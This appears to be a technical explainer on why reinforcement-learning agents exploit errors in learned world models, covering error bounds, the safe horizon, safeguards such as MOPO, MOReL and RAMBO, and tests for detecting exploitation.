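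If distribution shift causes much of a model's error, a model fitted to the current policy should predict more accurately. *Live in the Moment* (2022) compared such a model with the ordinary one from Janner and colleagues' method. The fitted model had a much smaller one-step error on the current policy. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, its error over longer rollouts was also much smaller.

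An agent that keeps collecting data can correct some of these errors. If training in the model sends the robot into the blocked passage, the robot records that it did not move, and the next version of the model can learn from that. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, can't correct errors this way. *RENEW* (2026) therefore describes model exploitation as the direct form that distribution shift takes in offline learning.

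### Errors that build up over a rollout

A rollout feeds the model's predictions back to it as inputs, and the first section showed how quickly the errors can grow. Distribution shift makes this worse, because after a wrong prediction the next input may be a state that never occurs in reality and is unlike anything in the training data, such as half a fireball or a robot partly inside a wall.

Selection also makes errors accumulate when they would otherwise tend to cancel. Suppose that at each step the agent has two equally good actions, and that the model's reward estimates have independent errors with standard deviation σ. Over a 20-step plan fixed in advance, positive and negative errors partly cancel, so their sum averages zero and is typically about 4.5σ in size. An agent that takes the better-looking action at each step overestimates its reward by 0.56σ per step on average, or about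 11σ over 20 steps. The gap grows with the length of the plan, because the typical error of a fixed plan grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the overestimate from selection grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Jia and colleagues found a similar dependence on distance in PushT. When they placed the goal twice as far away, half of one model's failures became scoring failures. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for compounding error, including models that plan at more than one timescale, and concludes that they help but none eliminates the problem.

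Long rollouts can still improve training despite their errors. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trained robot controllers that take images and written instructions as input, and longer imagined rollouts produced better policies throughout the range tested. The paper suggests this was because the agent earned a reward only for completing the task, and short rollouts often ended before it could succeed. The result covers only one model, which was trained specifically to limit compounding error, and only the rollout lengths tested.

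### The simulation lemma

How much model error can an agent tolerate? The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It compares the returns that the same policy earns in two environments with the same states and actions. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model knows them exactly. Let δ be the model's largest error in transition probabilities, measured as total variation distance, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event at the next step. If δ = 0.01, then for every state and action the model is at most one percentage point off about any event. The lemma says that for every policy π,

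|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

The gap between real and imagined return is at most the one-step error times roughly the square of the effective horizon. The horizon is squared because a longer run has more steps at which the model can diverge from reality, and each divergence can affect more of the later rewards.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this bound is far too loose over long horizons. The usual proof allows a fresh error of δ at every step, even after the errors add up to more than the whole probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the two environments still share. At least a fraction 1 − δ of it survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)^t survives t steps. With δ = 0.01, that is about 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. The resulting bound is

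|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.01. The effective horizon is also the largest possible return, since the reward is at most 1 per step.

| γ | Effective horizon | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No tighter bound is possible from the same information, because a simple example reaches it exactly. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has probability δ at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave.

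The lemma concerns one policy in two environments, but a designer wants to know how much return the agent loses by training in the wrong one. Let π* be the policy that is best in reality and π̂ the policy that is best in the model. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*),

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is how much the model underestimates the value of the best policy, and the second is how much it overestimates the value of the policy that scores highest in it. The lemma bounds each bracket, so the loss is at most twice that bound. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, an agent that learns the model's optimal policy loses at most 1.65 out of 10.

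A designer rarely knows δ. It is the largest error over all states and actions, while the loss in ordinary training is an average over recorded transitions. In the corridor, the model can predict perfectly in all three squares and still assign probability 1 to the blocked passage being clear. Its average error on the data is then 0, but δ is 1.

### Why a reversal almost always exists

The simulation lemma limits the size of errors in return, whereas exploitability, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues define it, concerns the order of policies. A model is exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such a pair exists under three conditions. First, some policies must differ in return, both in the model and in reality. Second, the ranking of policies by return must not be identical in the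 two. Third, the set of available policies must contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities.

The proof uses the slopes of real and imagined return. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. Near the current policy, real return rises by 3 for each unit of increase in the first probability and by 1 for each unit of increase in the second. In the model, the slopes are 3 and 2. Raising either probability therefore increases both real and imagined return. But if the first rises by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.02, real return changes by about 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, while imagined return changes by about 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. The new policy is better in reality but worse in the model, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair.

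Together, these slopes form a gradient, an arrow that points in the direction of steepest increase. If the gradients of the two returns point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. To rule out such changes throughout the open set, the gradients must point the same way at every policy in it.

In that case, the proof uses a special property of returns. Suppose a robot in a corridor with a single square goes right to the dock with probability p and otherwise bumps into the wall and tries again. With γ = 0.9, its return is p/(0.1 + 0.9p), one polynomial divided by another. Returns have this form in every environment with finitely many states and actions, and the values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere. So if the gradients of the model and reality agree in direction throughout a small open set, the two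 must rank all policies identically. The theorem excludes models that are equivalent to reality in this way.

The reversals can occur even among good policies, which a sensible training method might produce. The policies within any fixed margin of the best return contain an open set, however small the margin, so the theorem applies to them. It also applies to policies that pick the same action nearly every time in each state.

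How worrying this is depends on whether "near the best" refers to real or imagined returns. If all the policies have real returns within 0.1 of the best, a reversal among them can lower the real return by at most 0.1. But a designer who has only the model must judge by imagined returns, and policies within 0.1 of the best imagined return may have very different real returns, as with the two routes in the corridor, which were only 0.09 apart in the model.

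### Choosing from a short list

A designer might avoid open sets by comparing only a few finished policies, which offers some reassurance about reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies and any reward, a different reward exists that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair and still distinguishes some of them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues added a minor condition missing from the original proof.

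The argument relies on gradually changing the reward into its exact negative. By the end, every preference between policies has reversed, so at some point a first pair of policies must become tied. Stopping there gives a reward that ranks two policies equally but reverses no preference. A transition model has no negative, because probabilities can't fall below zero and must add up to 1. Return also changes in direct proportion to the reward, but it depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way.

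Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example in which no counterpart exists. There are two states and two actions, and each state pays 1 for a different action. The agent is equally likely to start in either state. One policy always picks the paying action, another never does, and a third picks the same action in both states, so it gets paid in only one of them. With γ = 0.9, the first policy earns 10, the second earns 0, and the third earns something in between, whatever the transition probabilities are. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies identically, so no model ranks them differently without a reversal.

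The general guarantee fails in this example, but harmlessly, because no model of that task could be exploitable on those three policies. The example does not show that exploitation is unavoidable on short lists of policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which tasks and lists allow an imperfect model to be safe, and they doubt that the answer is simple.

### The safe horizon

Even if some reversal nearly always exists, a designer can still try to rule out large ones. With the tolerance ε from the previous section, a reversal counts only if the two policies' returns differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model. Let B be Lobel and Parr's bound on the gap between a policy's real and imagined returns. To turn a real lead of more than ε into an imagined deficit of more than ε, the model must change the difference between the two returns by more than 2ε. It can shift each return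 by at most B, and so the difference by at most 2B. No such reversal is possible if B is no larger than ε.

Solving B = ε for the effective horizon gives what Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

For rewards between 0 and 1, no pair of models with error δ has a reversal larger than ε as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most H. With ε = 1, H = 1 + 1/√δ. Reducing the model error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, therefore raises H only about tenfold, from 11 to 101.

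A tolerance of 1 is much stricter at a horizon of 101, where it is about 1% of the largest possible return, than at a horizon of 11, where it is about 9%. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible return, the same equation gives a horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001. A hundredfold gain in accuracy then extends the horizon almost a hundredfold.

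Within the safe horizon, B is at most ε. An agent that adopts the model's best policy loses at most 2B, so within that horizon it loses at most 2ε. This limit doesn't cover the blocked passage. The model is completely wrong about the passage, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, barely more than a single step.

### Shorter plans when data are scarce

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues had already found in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that planning less far ahead can improve results when the model is poor. They distinguished the real task's discount factor from the one the planner uses. Designers had often planned with a lower discount factor to save computing time, assuming that the resulting plans would be somewhat worse.

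Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each, and fixed the real discount factor at 0.99. They estimated models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random behavior, planned with various discount factors, and scored the resulting policies in the true environment. In a typical environment, the loss was lowest at an intermediate factor, because planning with a very low factor gave too little weight to later rewards and planning with a very high one relied too much on the estimated model. The best factor rose as the data increased, but on average it was still well below 0.99 with 50 runs.

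Their explanation is that with a longer horizon, meaning a higher discount factor, random errors in the model can make more policies look optimal. If the rewards are fixed and the discount factor is 0, normally only one policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities, and it takes the largest immediate reward in every state. As the factor approaches 1, the number of policies that are optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities rises to at least 256 of the 1,024 in an environment of this size.

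With rewards of at most 1, their bound on the loss is

[1/(1 − γ_real) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2/(1 − γ)²] × √(ln(2SAK/η)/(2n)).

Here γ is the planner's discount factor, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and K is the number of policies that could be best. The model is estimated from n samples of each state-action pair, and η is the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, which falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which rises with γ. Quadrupling the data halves the second term, which raises the best γ and so lengthens the planning horizon.

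The same pattern appeared when the model was accurate but the planner could only sample it. In RockSample, a simulated exploration task, an intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of sampled runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

These results agree in direction with the safe horizon, but Jiang and colleagues count the return that an agent loses by ignoring distant rewards, which the safe horizon leaves out. If a designer cares about the next 100 steps but plans over 11, the guarantee covers only how policies compare over those 11 steps. The policy that does best over 11 steps may do poorly over 100.

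### How much the worst case matters

The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but the reversal may be tiny. Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculated the largest reversal for two exploitable models found by computer search, with γ = 0.9 and a largest possible return of 10. The first model had an error δ of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66. The second had a smaller error, 0.64, but a much larger reversal, 4.35, so the size of the error was a poor guide to the size of the reversal in these models. Both reversals were well within the limits set by the formula behind the safe horizon, which allowed reversals of up to 8.79 for the first model and 8.52 for the second.

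A worst-case bound can also be misleading. Janner and colleagues derived one for rollouts that start from real states and last only k steps. According to this bound, the best choice was k = 0, which means not using the model at all. They had derived it by assuming that model error grows rapidly as the policy changes. When they replaced that assumption with a growth rate estimated from their measurements, the formula favoured short rollouts for models that were accurate enough, and they based a successful method on such rollouts.

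The worst case for the safe horizon can occur in a simple environment with two states. One gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and has no exit. In reality, the first action is safe and the second has a 1% chance at each step of sending the agent to the bad state, but the model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, the true return is 11 for the safe action and 10 for the risky one. The model predicts the opposite, so an agent trained in it will always pick the risky action.

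Optimisation pushes an agent part of the way towards the worst case. Training searches over policies, so it tends to find the one whose return the model overestimates most. But usually nobody searches for the most harmful model, and an ordinary model's errors may not inflate the predicted return of any policy that training can reach. The bounds assume the worst combination of policy and model, so they can be too pessimistic. Average error on test data can be too optimistic, because it ignores the search over policies.

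The proofs about reversals and the safe horizon cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. Robots move through continuous space, and agents that see through cameras rarely know the full state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave these cases to future work. Even in a finite environment, a neural network may have fewer adjustable weights than there are action probabilities to set. The policies it can produce then contain no open set, so the theorem does not apply directly. A small set of policies still does not guarantee safety, because Ha and Schmidhuber's small Doom controller exploited errors in its learned model.

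The optimizer's curse and distribution shift do not require a finite number of states. For most practical systems, they are better supported than the theorem as explanations of why training finds a model's errors. They also suggest that a designer should reduce the errors that differ between plans, compare fewer plans or keep the policy close to the data.

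## Keeping the policy where the model can be trusted

Researchers have developed several ways to stop a policy from learning to exploit a forward model's errors. Most of them keep the policy, or the rollouts it learns from, near situations where the model has enough data. Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting made their whole Doom model less predictable, including the parts it had learned well. Most of the methods below instead try to detect where the model is unreliable and intervene only there.

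### Many models instead of one

PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011, uses a Gaussian process as its forward model. For each state and action, the Gaussian process returns a bell curve of possible next states, narrow near recorded transitions and wide far from them. PILCO carries this spread through the whole rollout and scores a policy by its expected performance over all the outcomes, so a single overoptimistic prediction about an unfamiliar state has little influence on the score.

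Gaussian processes have worked mainly in tasks with few state variables, as Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) note in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*. Their own method, ME-TRPO, uses an ensemble of neural networks and picks one at random to predict each step of an imagined rollout. If a trick works in only one of five networks and needs that network for ten steps in a row, it will succeed in about one rollout in ten million, so the policy is almost never rewarded for it.

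ME-TRPO also uses the ensemble to decide when to stop training the policy and collect more real data. After every five updates, it calculates the share of models in which the policy has improved. It stops training if that share falls below 70% and doesn't soon recover.

ME-TRPO used about a hundredth of the data to match the best model-free methods, which learn from real experience without a forward model, on six simulated robots. When Kurutach and colleagues used one model instead of an ensemble to control a simulated swimmer, predicted return rose during policy training while real return fell. Results improved with 5, 10 and 20 models, most clearly on the harder tasks. Averaging the models' predictions, or taking their median, did not prevent exploitation on the half-cheetah, presumably because a single combined prediction hides the disagreement between models.

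PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an ensemble of models for planning instead of policy training. Each model predicts a bell curve over possible next states. The width of the curve represents randomness in the world, and the differences between models represent uncertainty due to missing data. PETS simulates each candidate sequence of actions many times with different models, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the state it reaches. Replanning limits the effect of a wrong prediction, but the planner can still pick a bad first action.

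### Short rollouts from real states

ME-TRPO's rollouts lasted 100 or 200 steps, so errors had time to build up. Janner and colleagues used shorter rollouts in their method, MBPO. It picks a recorded real state at random, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from there, and trains the policy on many such fragments. The agent can practise the last part of a task without the model having to predict everything before it.

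Their bound on the resulting error shows when a longer rollout is worthwhile. Let ε_π be the change in the policy since it collected the data, ε_m′ the model's error on the states that the current policy visits, and r the largest possible reward. If J_k(π) is the return estimated with rollouts of k steps, their formula simplifies to

J(π) ≥ J_k(π) − 2r[γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m′/(1 − γ)].

The first term accounts for starting from states the old policy reached, and it shrinks as k grows. The second accounts for model error and grows with k. Adding one more step to a k-step rollout improves the bound if ε_m′ is smaller than γᵏε_π. At γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is half the policy change, 11 steps if it is nine-tenths, and zero if the two are equal. Under the paper's more pessimistic bound, using the model never helps, because that bound replaces ε_m′ with ε_m + 2ε_π,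 where ε_m is the error on the old policy's states, and this sum is always larger than γᵏε_π.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule tested increased the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. The model was accurate enough to produce usable 200-step rollouts, yet policies trained on them did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the model-free method it builds on did after 3 million. Giving that model-free method as many updates as MBPO, but no imagined data, made it learn only slightly faster on Hopper, so the model accounted for most of the gain.

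The policies also showed little sign of exploiting the model. On Hopper, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns.

Short rollouts make the algorithm rely more on a learned estimate of all the rewards that come after the rollout ends. The algorithm multiplies this estimate by γᵏ, where k is the number of steps in the rollout. At γ = 0.99, the estimate counts at 95% of its value after five steps, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue that overestimates in this term can dominate when rollouts are short. This is one reason short-rollout methods can fail even with perfect dynamics.

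MBPO also relies on new data to correct the model's errors, so an agent that learns offline needs another safeguard.

### Charging for uncertainty

One option is to multiply the model's uncertainty by a number λ and subtract the result from the predicted reward. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 5 for a familiar plan, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and a reward of 9 for an unfamiliar plan, with an uncertainty of 3. The adjusted rewards are then 5 − 0.2λ and 9 − 3λ.

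| λ | Familiar plan | Unfamiliar plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | Unfamiliar |
| 1 | 4.8 | 6 | Unfamiliar |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3 | Familiar |

As λ increases, the choice switches from the unfamiliar plan to the familiar one at λ ≈ 1.43. Which λ is better depends on the real value of the unfamiliar plan, which can't be determined from the data. Suppose the familiar plan really is worth 5. Setting λ to 2 then loses 4 if the unfamiliar plan is worth 9, while setting λ to 1 loses 4 if it is worth 1.

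Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply this charge at every step of an imagined rollout. The agent trains on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) is the estimated uncertainty about the outcome of action a in state s. They prove that the right penalty makes the imagined return a safe underestimate. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that u is never smaller than the model's true error, measured as total variation distance. An error of size u can misjudge the value of the next state by at most u/(1 − γ), because no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Setting λ = γ/(1 − γ) therefore covers the worst case. Let J̃ be the penalized return, and let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along the rollouts of policy π. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalized return, then for any other policy π

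J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The trained policy's return is therefore at least as high as any other policy's return minus twice that other policy's total penalty. The policy that collected the data should have a small penalty, because the model learned from the states that policy visited, so the trained policy should do about as well or better.

The guarantee is hard to use directly. At γ = 0.99 it requires λ = 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from a reward that can't exceed 1. Nobody can guarantee that u covers the true error, either. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ and set u to the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this choice of u has no theoretical guarantee. That standard deviation includes randomness in the world, so a robot facing the randomly opening door would still be penalized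 after a thousand visits, although it could learn nothing more about the door. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes such methods as typically basing the penalty on ensemble disagreement, and that penalty would disappear once the members agreed on the odds.

They tested both versions offline, along with a version given the model's true error. In two of the tasks, the data came from robots learning to run forward, but the new reward was for jumping while running (the half-cheetah) or running at an angle of 30 degrees (the ant). The table gives average returns.

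| Penalty | Half-cheetah running | Half-cheetah jumping | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | 3,819 | not available |

The penalty made almost no difference to ordinary running, which the data covered, but a large difference when the policy had to leave the data, although jumping results without a penalty varied widely between runs. Under the new rewards, the best runs in the data would have earned 1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for running at an angle. Agents penalized by the largest predicted standard deviation beat both scores, while those penalized by disagreement beat the jumping score but fell just short of the other.

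The ant fell short of the best recorded run when it had to run at 60 or 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, its average return was 841, compared with 1,954 for the best recorded run. At 90 degrees, it was −503, compared with 839.

MOPO also did badly on some narrow datasets. Scores here are scaled so that random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO scored 18 on data from one half-trained policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, while a model-free method that stays close to the recorded behavior scored 81. On a Hopper dataset that included expert runs, MOPO scored 24, MOPO without its penalty scored 56, and imitating the data scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance present in its data.

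### Ending the run where models disagree

MOPO's penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps if the reward is high enough. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict cutoff instead. It trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions for a given state and action. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the agent moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a fixed penalty κ at every step.

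In the corridor, suppose that κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that the models disagree about the side passage. Turning into the passage earns nothing on the first move and −1 on every later one, for a return of −9. Walking right has a return of 0.81, so the robot walks right even if some of the models predict a high return from the passage.

If rewards lie between −R and R and the model has the right starting states, the return in this pessimistic model can exceed the real return by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest model error in the known region. The blocked passage made the earlier guarantees useless because the model was completely wrong about it. Here the passage doesn't count towards α if the detector flags it.

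This restriction can lower the return, because the best policy may need to enter situations where the model can't be trusted. If it first does so at step T, the resulting loss is at most 2Rγᵀ/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 18 for T = 1 but only about 0.1 for T = 50. Better data make T later. On Ant, Kidambi and colleagues obtained a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from random behavior.

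In the same training without the HALT state, real return on Hopper, Walker2d and the half-cheetah could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. With the HALT state, it rose almost steadily, and the predicted return never substantially exceeded the real one. Over 12 standard datasets, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO averaged 37 on the scale from random to expert. But MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah datasets, so a hard limit was not always better than a reward penalty.

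### When every model makes the same mistake

ME-TRPO, MOPO with a disagreement penalty and MOReL all rely on differences between models to expose errors. But the members of an ensemble usually have the same design and learn from the same data, so they can share errors. Each member's prediction is the truth plus an error b that all members share and an error eᵢ of its own. Disagreement measures only the spread of the eᵢ. Adding members averages out the individual errors but leaves b unchanged.

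Suppose the unfamiliar plan is really worth 1, but four models value it at 8.9, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1. The average is 9, and the standard deviation is only 0.07, less than the familiar plan's 0.2. The penalized scores are 9 − 0.07λ for the unfamiliar plan and 5 − 0.2λ for the familiar one. The unfamiliar plan scores higher for every λ, and raising λ increases its lead.

The other safeguards fail in the same way. MOReL's detector would mark the plan as known, and ME-TRPO's 70% rule would pass it because the policy improves in every ensemble member. In the corridor, for example, if the robot has only ever moved through open squares, all four networks may have learned that a move always succeeds, and they will all predict that the passage is clear.

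*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared uncertainty penalties with the model's true error and with distance from the recorded data. The penalties identified the model's errors well, but unfamiliar situations less well. Error did not always increase with distance from the data, so a model can be accurate in situations the data doesn't cover. These results support using disagreement as a warning sign, but a penalty that usually tracks error can still miss a few large shared mistakes, and training searches for policies that exploit them.

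### Worst-case models and familiar plans

Two other methods don't need models to disagree. RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) introduced in *RAMBO-RL*, trains the policy against a model that training has made deliberately unfavorable. The policy should have the highest return in the worst model that still fits the data:

maximize over π the minimum over T̂ of J_T̂(π),

where T̂ ranges over the models close to the one that best fits the recorded transitions. Finding the true minimum is impractical, so the algorithm alternates. First it updates the policy to raise imagined return. Then it updates the model to reduce the loss

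w × (imagined return of the policy) − (average log-probability of the recorded transitions),

where w is a small weight. In the corridor, the recorded moves hold the predictions for squares 1 to 3 in place. No recorded move covers the passage, so the first term pushes the prediction there towards "blocked". This can happen even if every model in an ensemble began by predicting that the passage was clear, so the method can, in principle, remove a shared mistake.

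Across 12 datasets for simulated robots, RAMBO's total score was 826, compared with 694 without the adversarial updates, 773 for MOReL and 413 for MOPO. Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, which a designer working offline may not be able to do. When they chose with a rule that used only information from training, the total was 786. One of the three settings, w = 0, turned off adversarial training, and it worked best on some datasets.

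RAMBO did poorly in mazes, scoring a total of 67 over six datasets, while the best model-free method scored 378. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may be too aggressive in mazes and run into walls. That would be surprising for a method designed to be pessimistic, but RAMBO's alternating updates only approximate the worst case.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* instead rewards a plan for being familiar. Its planner maximizes

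predicted return + α log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of short stretches x of the plan, judged by past experience, and α sets how much familiarity counts. The paper doesn't calculate p(x) directly. It trains a network to remove artificial noise from recorded stretches of behavior. The network changes a familiar stretch very little and an unfamiliar one a lot, and the planner subtracts the squared size of the change from the predicted return.

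In one test, the planner had to raise a simulated chemical reactor's production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The forward model had trained on about half a million steps. Without the familiarity term, the planner changed the valve settings abruptly, and when the simulator ran the plan, the pressure exceeded its limit. With the term, the planner brought the reactor to its targets in about ten hours, much faster than a hand-designed controller did.

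The paper also tested planners on ensembles trained with PETS to control the half-cheetah. A planner that sampled action sequences scored about 11,000 without the term and 13,000 with it, with a spread of roughly 3,000 in both cases. A planner that followed the gradient of the predicted reward failed completely without the term and scored about 12,800 with it. An ensemble alone therefore did not stop the stronger optimizer from exploiting the model.

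A planner could also exploit errors in the network that measures familiarity. The paper argues that a denoising network is less vulnerable because it learns the slope of log p(x) directly, but it does not prove this. The method also stopped improving after about ten episodes and never reached the level that PETS eventually did. The paper attributes this at least partly to a lack of exploration. An agent that keeps choosing familiar plans collects familiar data, so its model doesn't improve in unfamiliar situations.

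### The price of pessimism

Pessimistic methods avoid unfamiliar actions even when they are good. Ni and colleagues show this with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. The agent makes 100 pulls. Every pull in the dataset comes from one machine, which pays 1 half the time.

Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble on this dataset. Its members' predictions differed about ten times as much for the untried machine as for the recorded one. With a large enough penalty, the agent always picks the recorded machine and earns about 50, even if the untried machine pays out nine times in ten and would earn the agent about 90.

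Their alternative is an agent that maximizes its average return over all the models in the ensemble, with no penalty. It remembers what has happened since its first pull, so it can try the untried machine and switch back if the results are bad. In their experiments, this agent clearly outperformed the pessimistic one when the untried machine was the better choice, and did slightly worse when it wasn't.

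To see why, suppose the agent pulls the untried machine ten times and stays with it only if it pays at least five times.

| How often the untried machine pays | Pessimistic agent | Agent that tries it ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | about 46 |
| 90% | 50 | about 90 |

If every chance of payment from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the rule earns about 60 on average. The pessimistic agent does better only when the untried machine is worse, and then by at most 5.

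The comparison depends on how much harm a bad pull does. Here each failed attempt loses at most half a point on average, and the agent has many pulls left to make up the loss. If the untried action could destroy the robot or harm a patient, ten trials would be too dangerous, and refusing the action could be right even if it is probably good. The policy also needs memory. If it uses only the current state, it can't learn from its first pulls, so averaging over models doesn't teach it to experiment.

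The harm from pessimism also depends on the quality of the data, and is small if the recorded behavior already includes the best actions. Ni and colleagues therefore expect their approach to help most with low-quality data, where the best actions are rare or missing.

### What current methods keep

Researchers have kept using ensembles while changing how they use them. Ni and colleagues' 2026 algorithm, NEUBAY, still trains several networks and treats their disagreement as a measure of missing data. Like MBPO, it starts rollouts from recorded states. It drops the penalty and the short fixed limit on rollout length, and ends a rollout only when disagreement passes a threshold. Its rollouts routinely run for 64 to 512 steps, and its results are competitive with those of leading pessimistic methods.

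Penalties also remain in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives r − λu as the general formula for offline learning with a model, and the chemotherapy paper applies MOPO's version to treatment planning. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's absorbing state but gives the agent a reward of 0 there instead of a penalty.

If ordinary rewards are positive, an absorbing state worth 0 discourages the agent from entering unknown territory. If every ordinary step has a reward of -1, the same state gives the agent a reason to seek out situations the model doesn't know. MOReL avoids this by giving its absorbing state, HALT, a reward no higher than the lowest ordinary reward. When NEUBAY cuts a rollout short, it adds its learned estimate of later rewards. Leaving the known region therefore neither penalizes the agent nor lets it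 avoid future negative rewards, but any error in the estimate still affects the policy.

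## Detecting exploitation and ruling out other causes

The safeguards in the previous section are based on the assumption that policies fail because the forward model is wrong. Other faults in training can produce the same symptom, a policy with a high predicted return but a low actual return. Four tests help tell the causes apart.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Needs the real environment? |
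|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one policy's imagined and real returns | How wrong the predicted return was | Which component was wrong | Yes |
| Measure ensemble disagreement along the policy's path | Reliance on uncertain predictions | Errors that all members share | No |
| Score the policy in a second, independently trained model | Gains that exist only in the first model | Errors that both models share | No |
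| Repeat the training with the true dynamics | Whether the failure depends on model error at all | How good a particular model is | Yes, and it must be possible to start from any recorded state |

### The gap between imagined and real return

Janner and colleagues found a high correlation on Hopper between one trained policy's running total of reward in the model and its running total in the real environment. They concluded that the policy might not be exploiting the model at all, but the correlation alone is weak evidence, and the gap between the totals is more informative. A robot that keeps hopping earns reward at nearly every step, so both totals rise and would correlate even if the model overstated every reward by half.

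They also recorded 450 steps of real hopping and replayed the same actions in the model 1,000 times. The predictions spread out, and the regular up-and-down motion gradually disappeared. The returns agreed better than the movements did, perhaps because a policy can react to the predicted state and correct its balance, while a fixed list of actions can't. So close agreement in return doesn't mean the model predicts the motion correctly.

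Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, made a similar check on a planner that takes five action sequences from a learned policy, adjusts each one once in the direction that raises predicted return, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upright, predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They attribute the small difference to the short planning horizon and the replanning at every step, and caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

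The planner also had few opportunities to find errors. It evaluated the model 75 times per step, compared with 120,000 times for two other planners in the same experiments. The agent averaged 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on this task in those experiments, so a small gap doesn't mean that an agent performs well.

A large gap between imagined and real return does not prove exploitation either. The robot with slipping wheels had a gap even though it had chosen the best policy, and the optimizer's curse creates one even when a planner picks correctly. Tracking both returns during training helps. If imagined return keeps rising while real return falls, as it did for Kurutach and colleagues' simulated swimmer, further training is making the policy worse. Measuring real return precisely takes many runs. If returns vary by 50 points from run to run, an average over ten runs is uncertain by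 about 16 points, which is too much to detect a gap of 10. With 100 runs, the uncertainty falls to 5.

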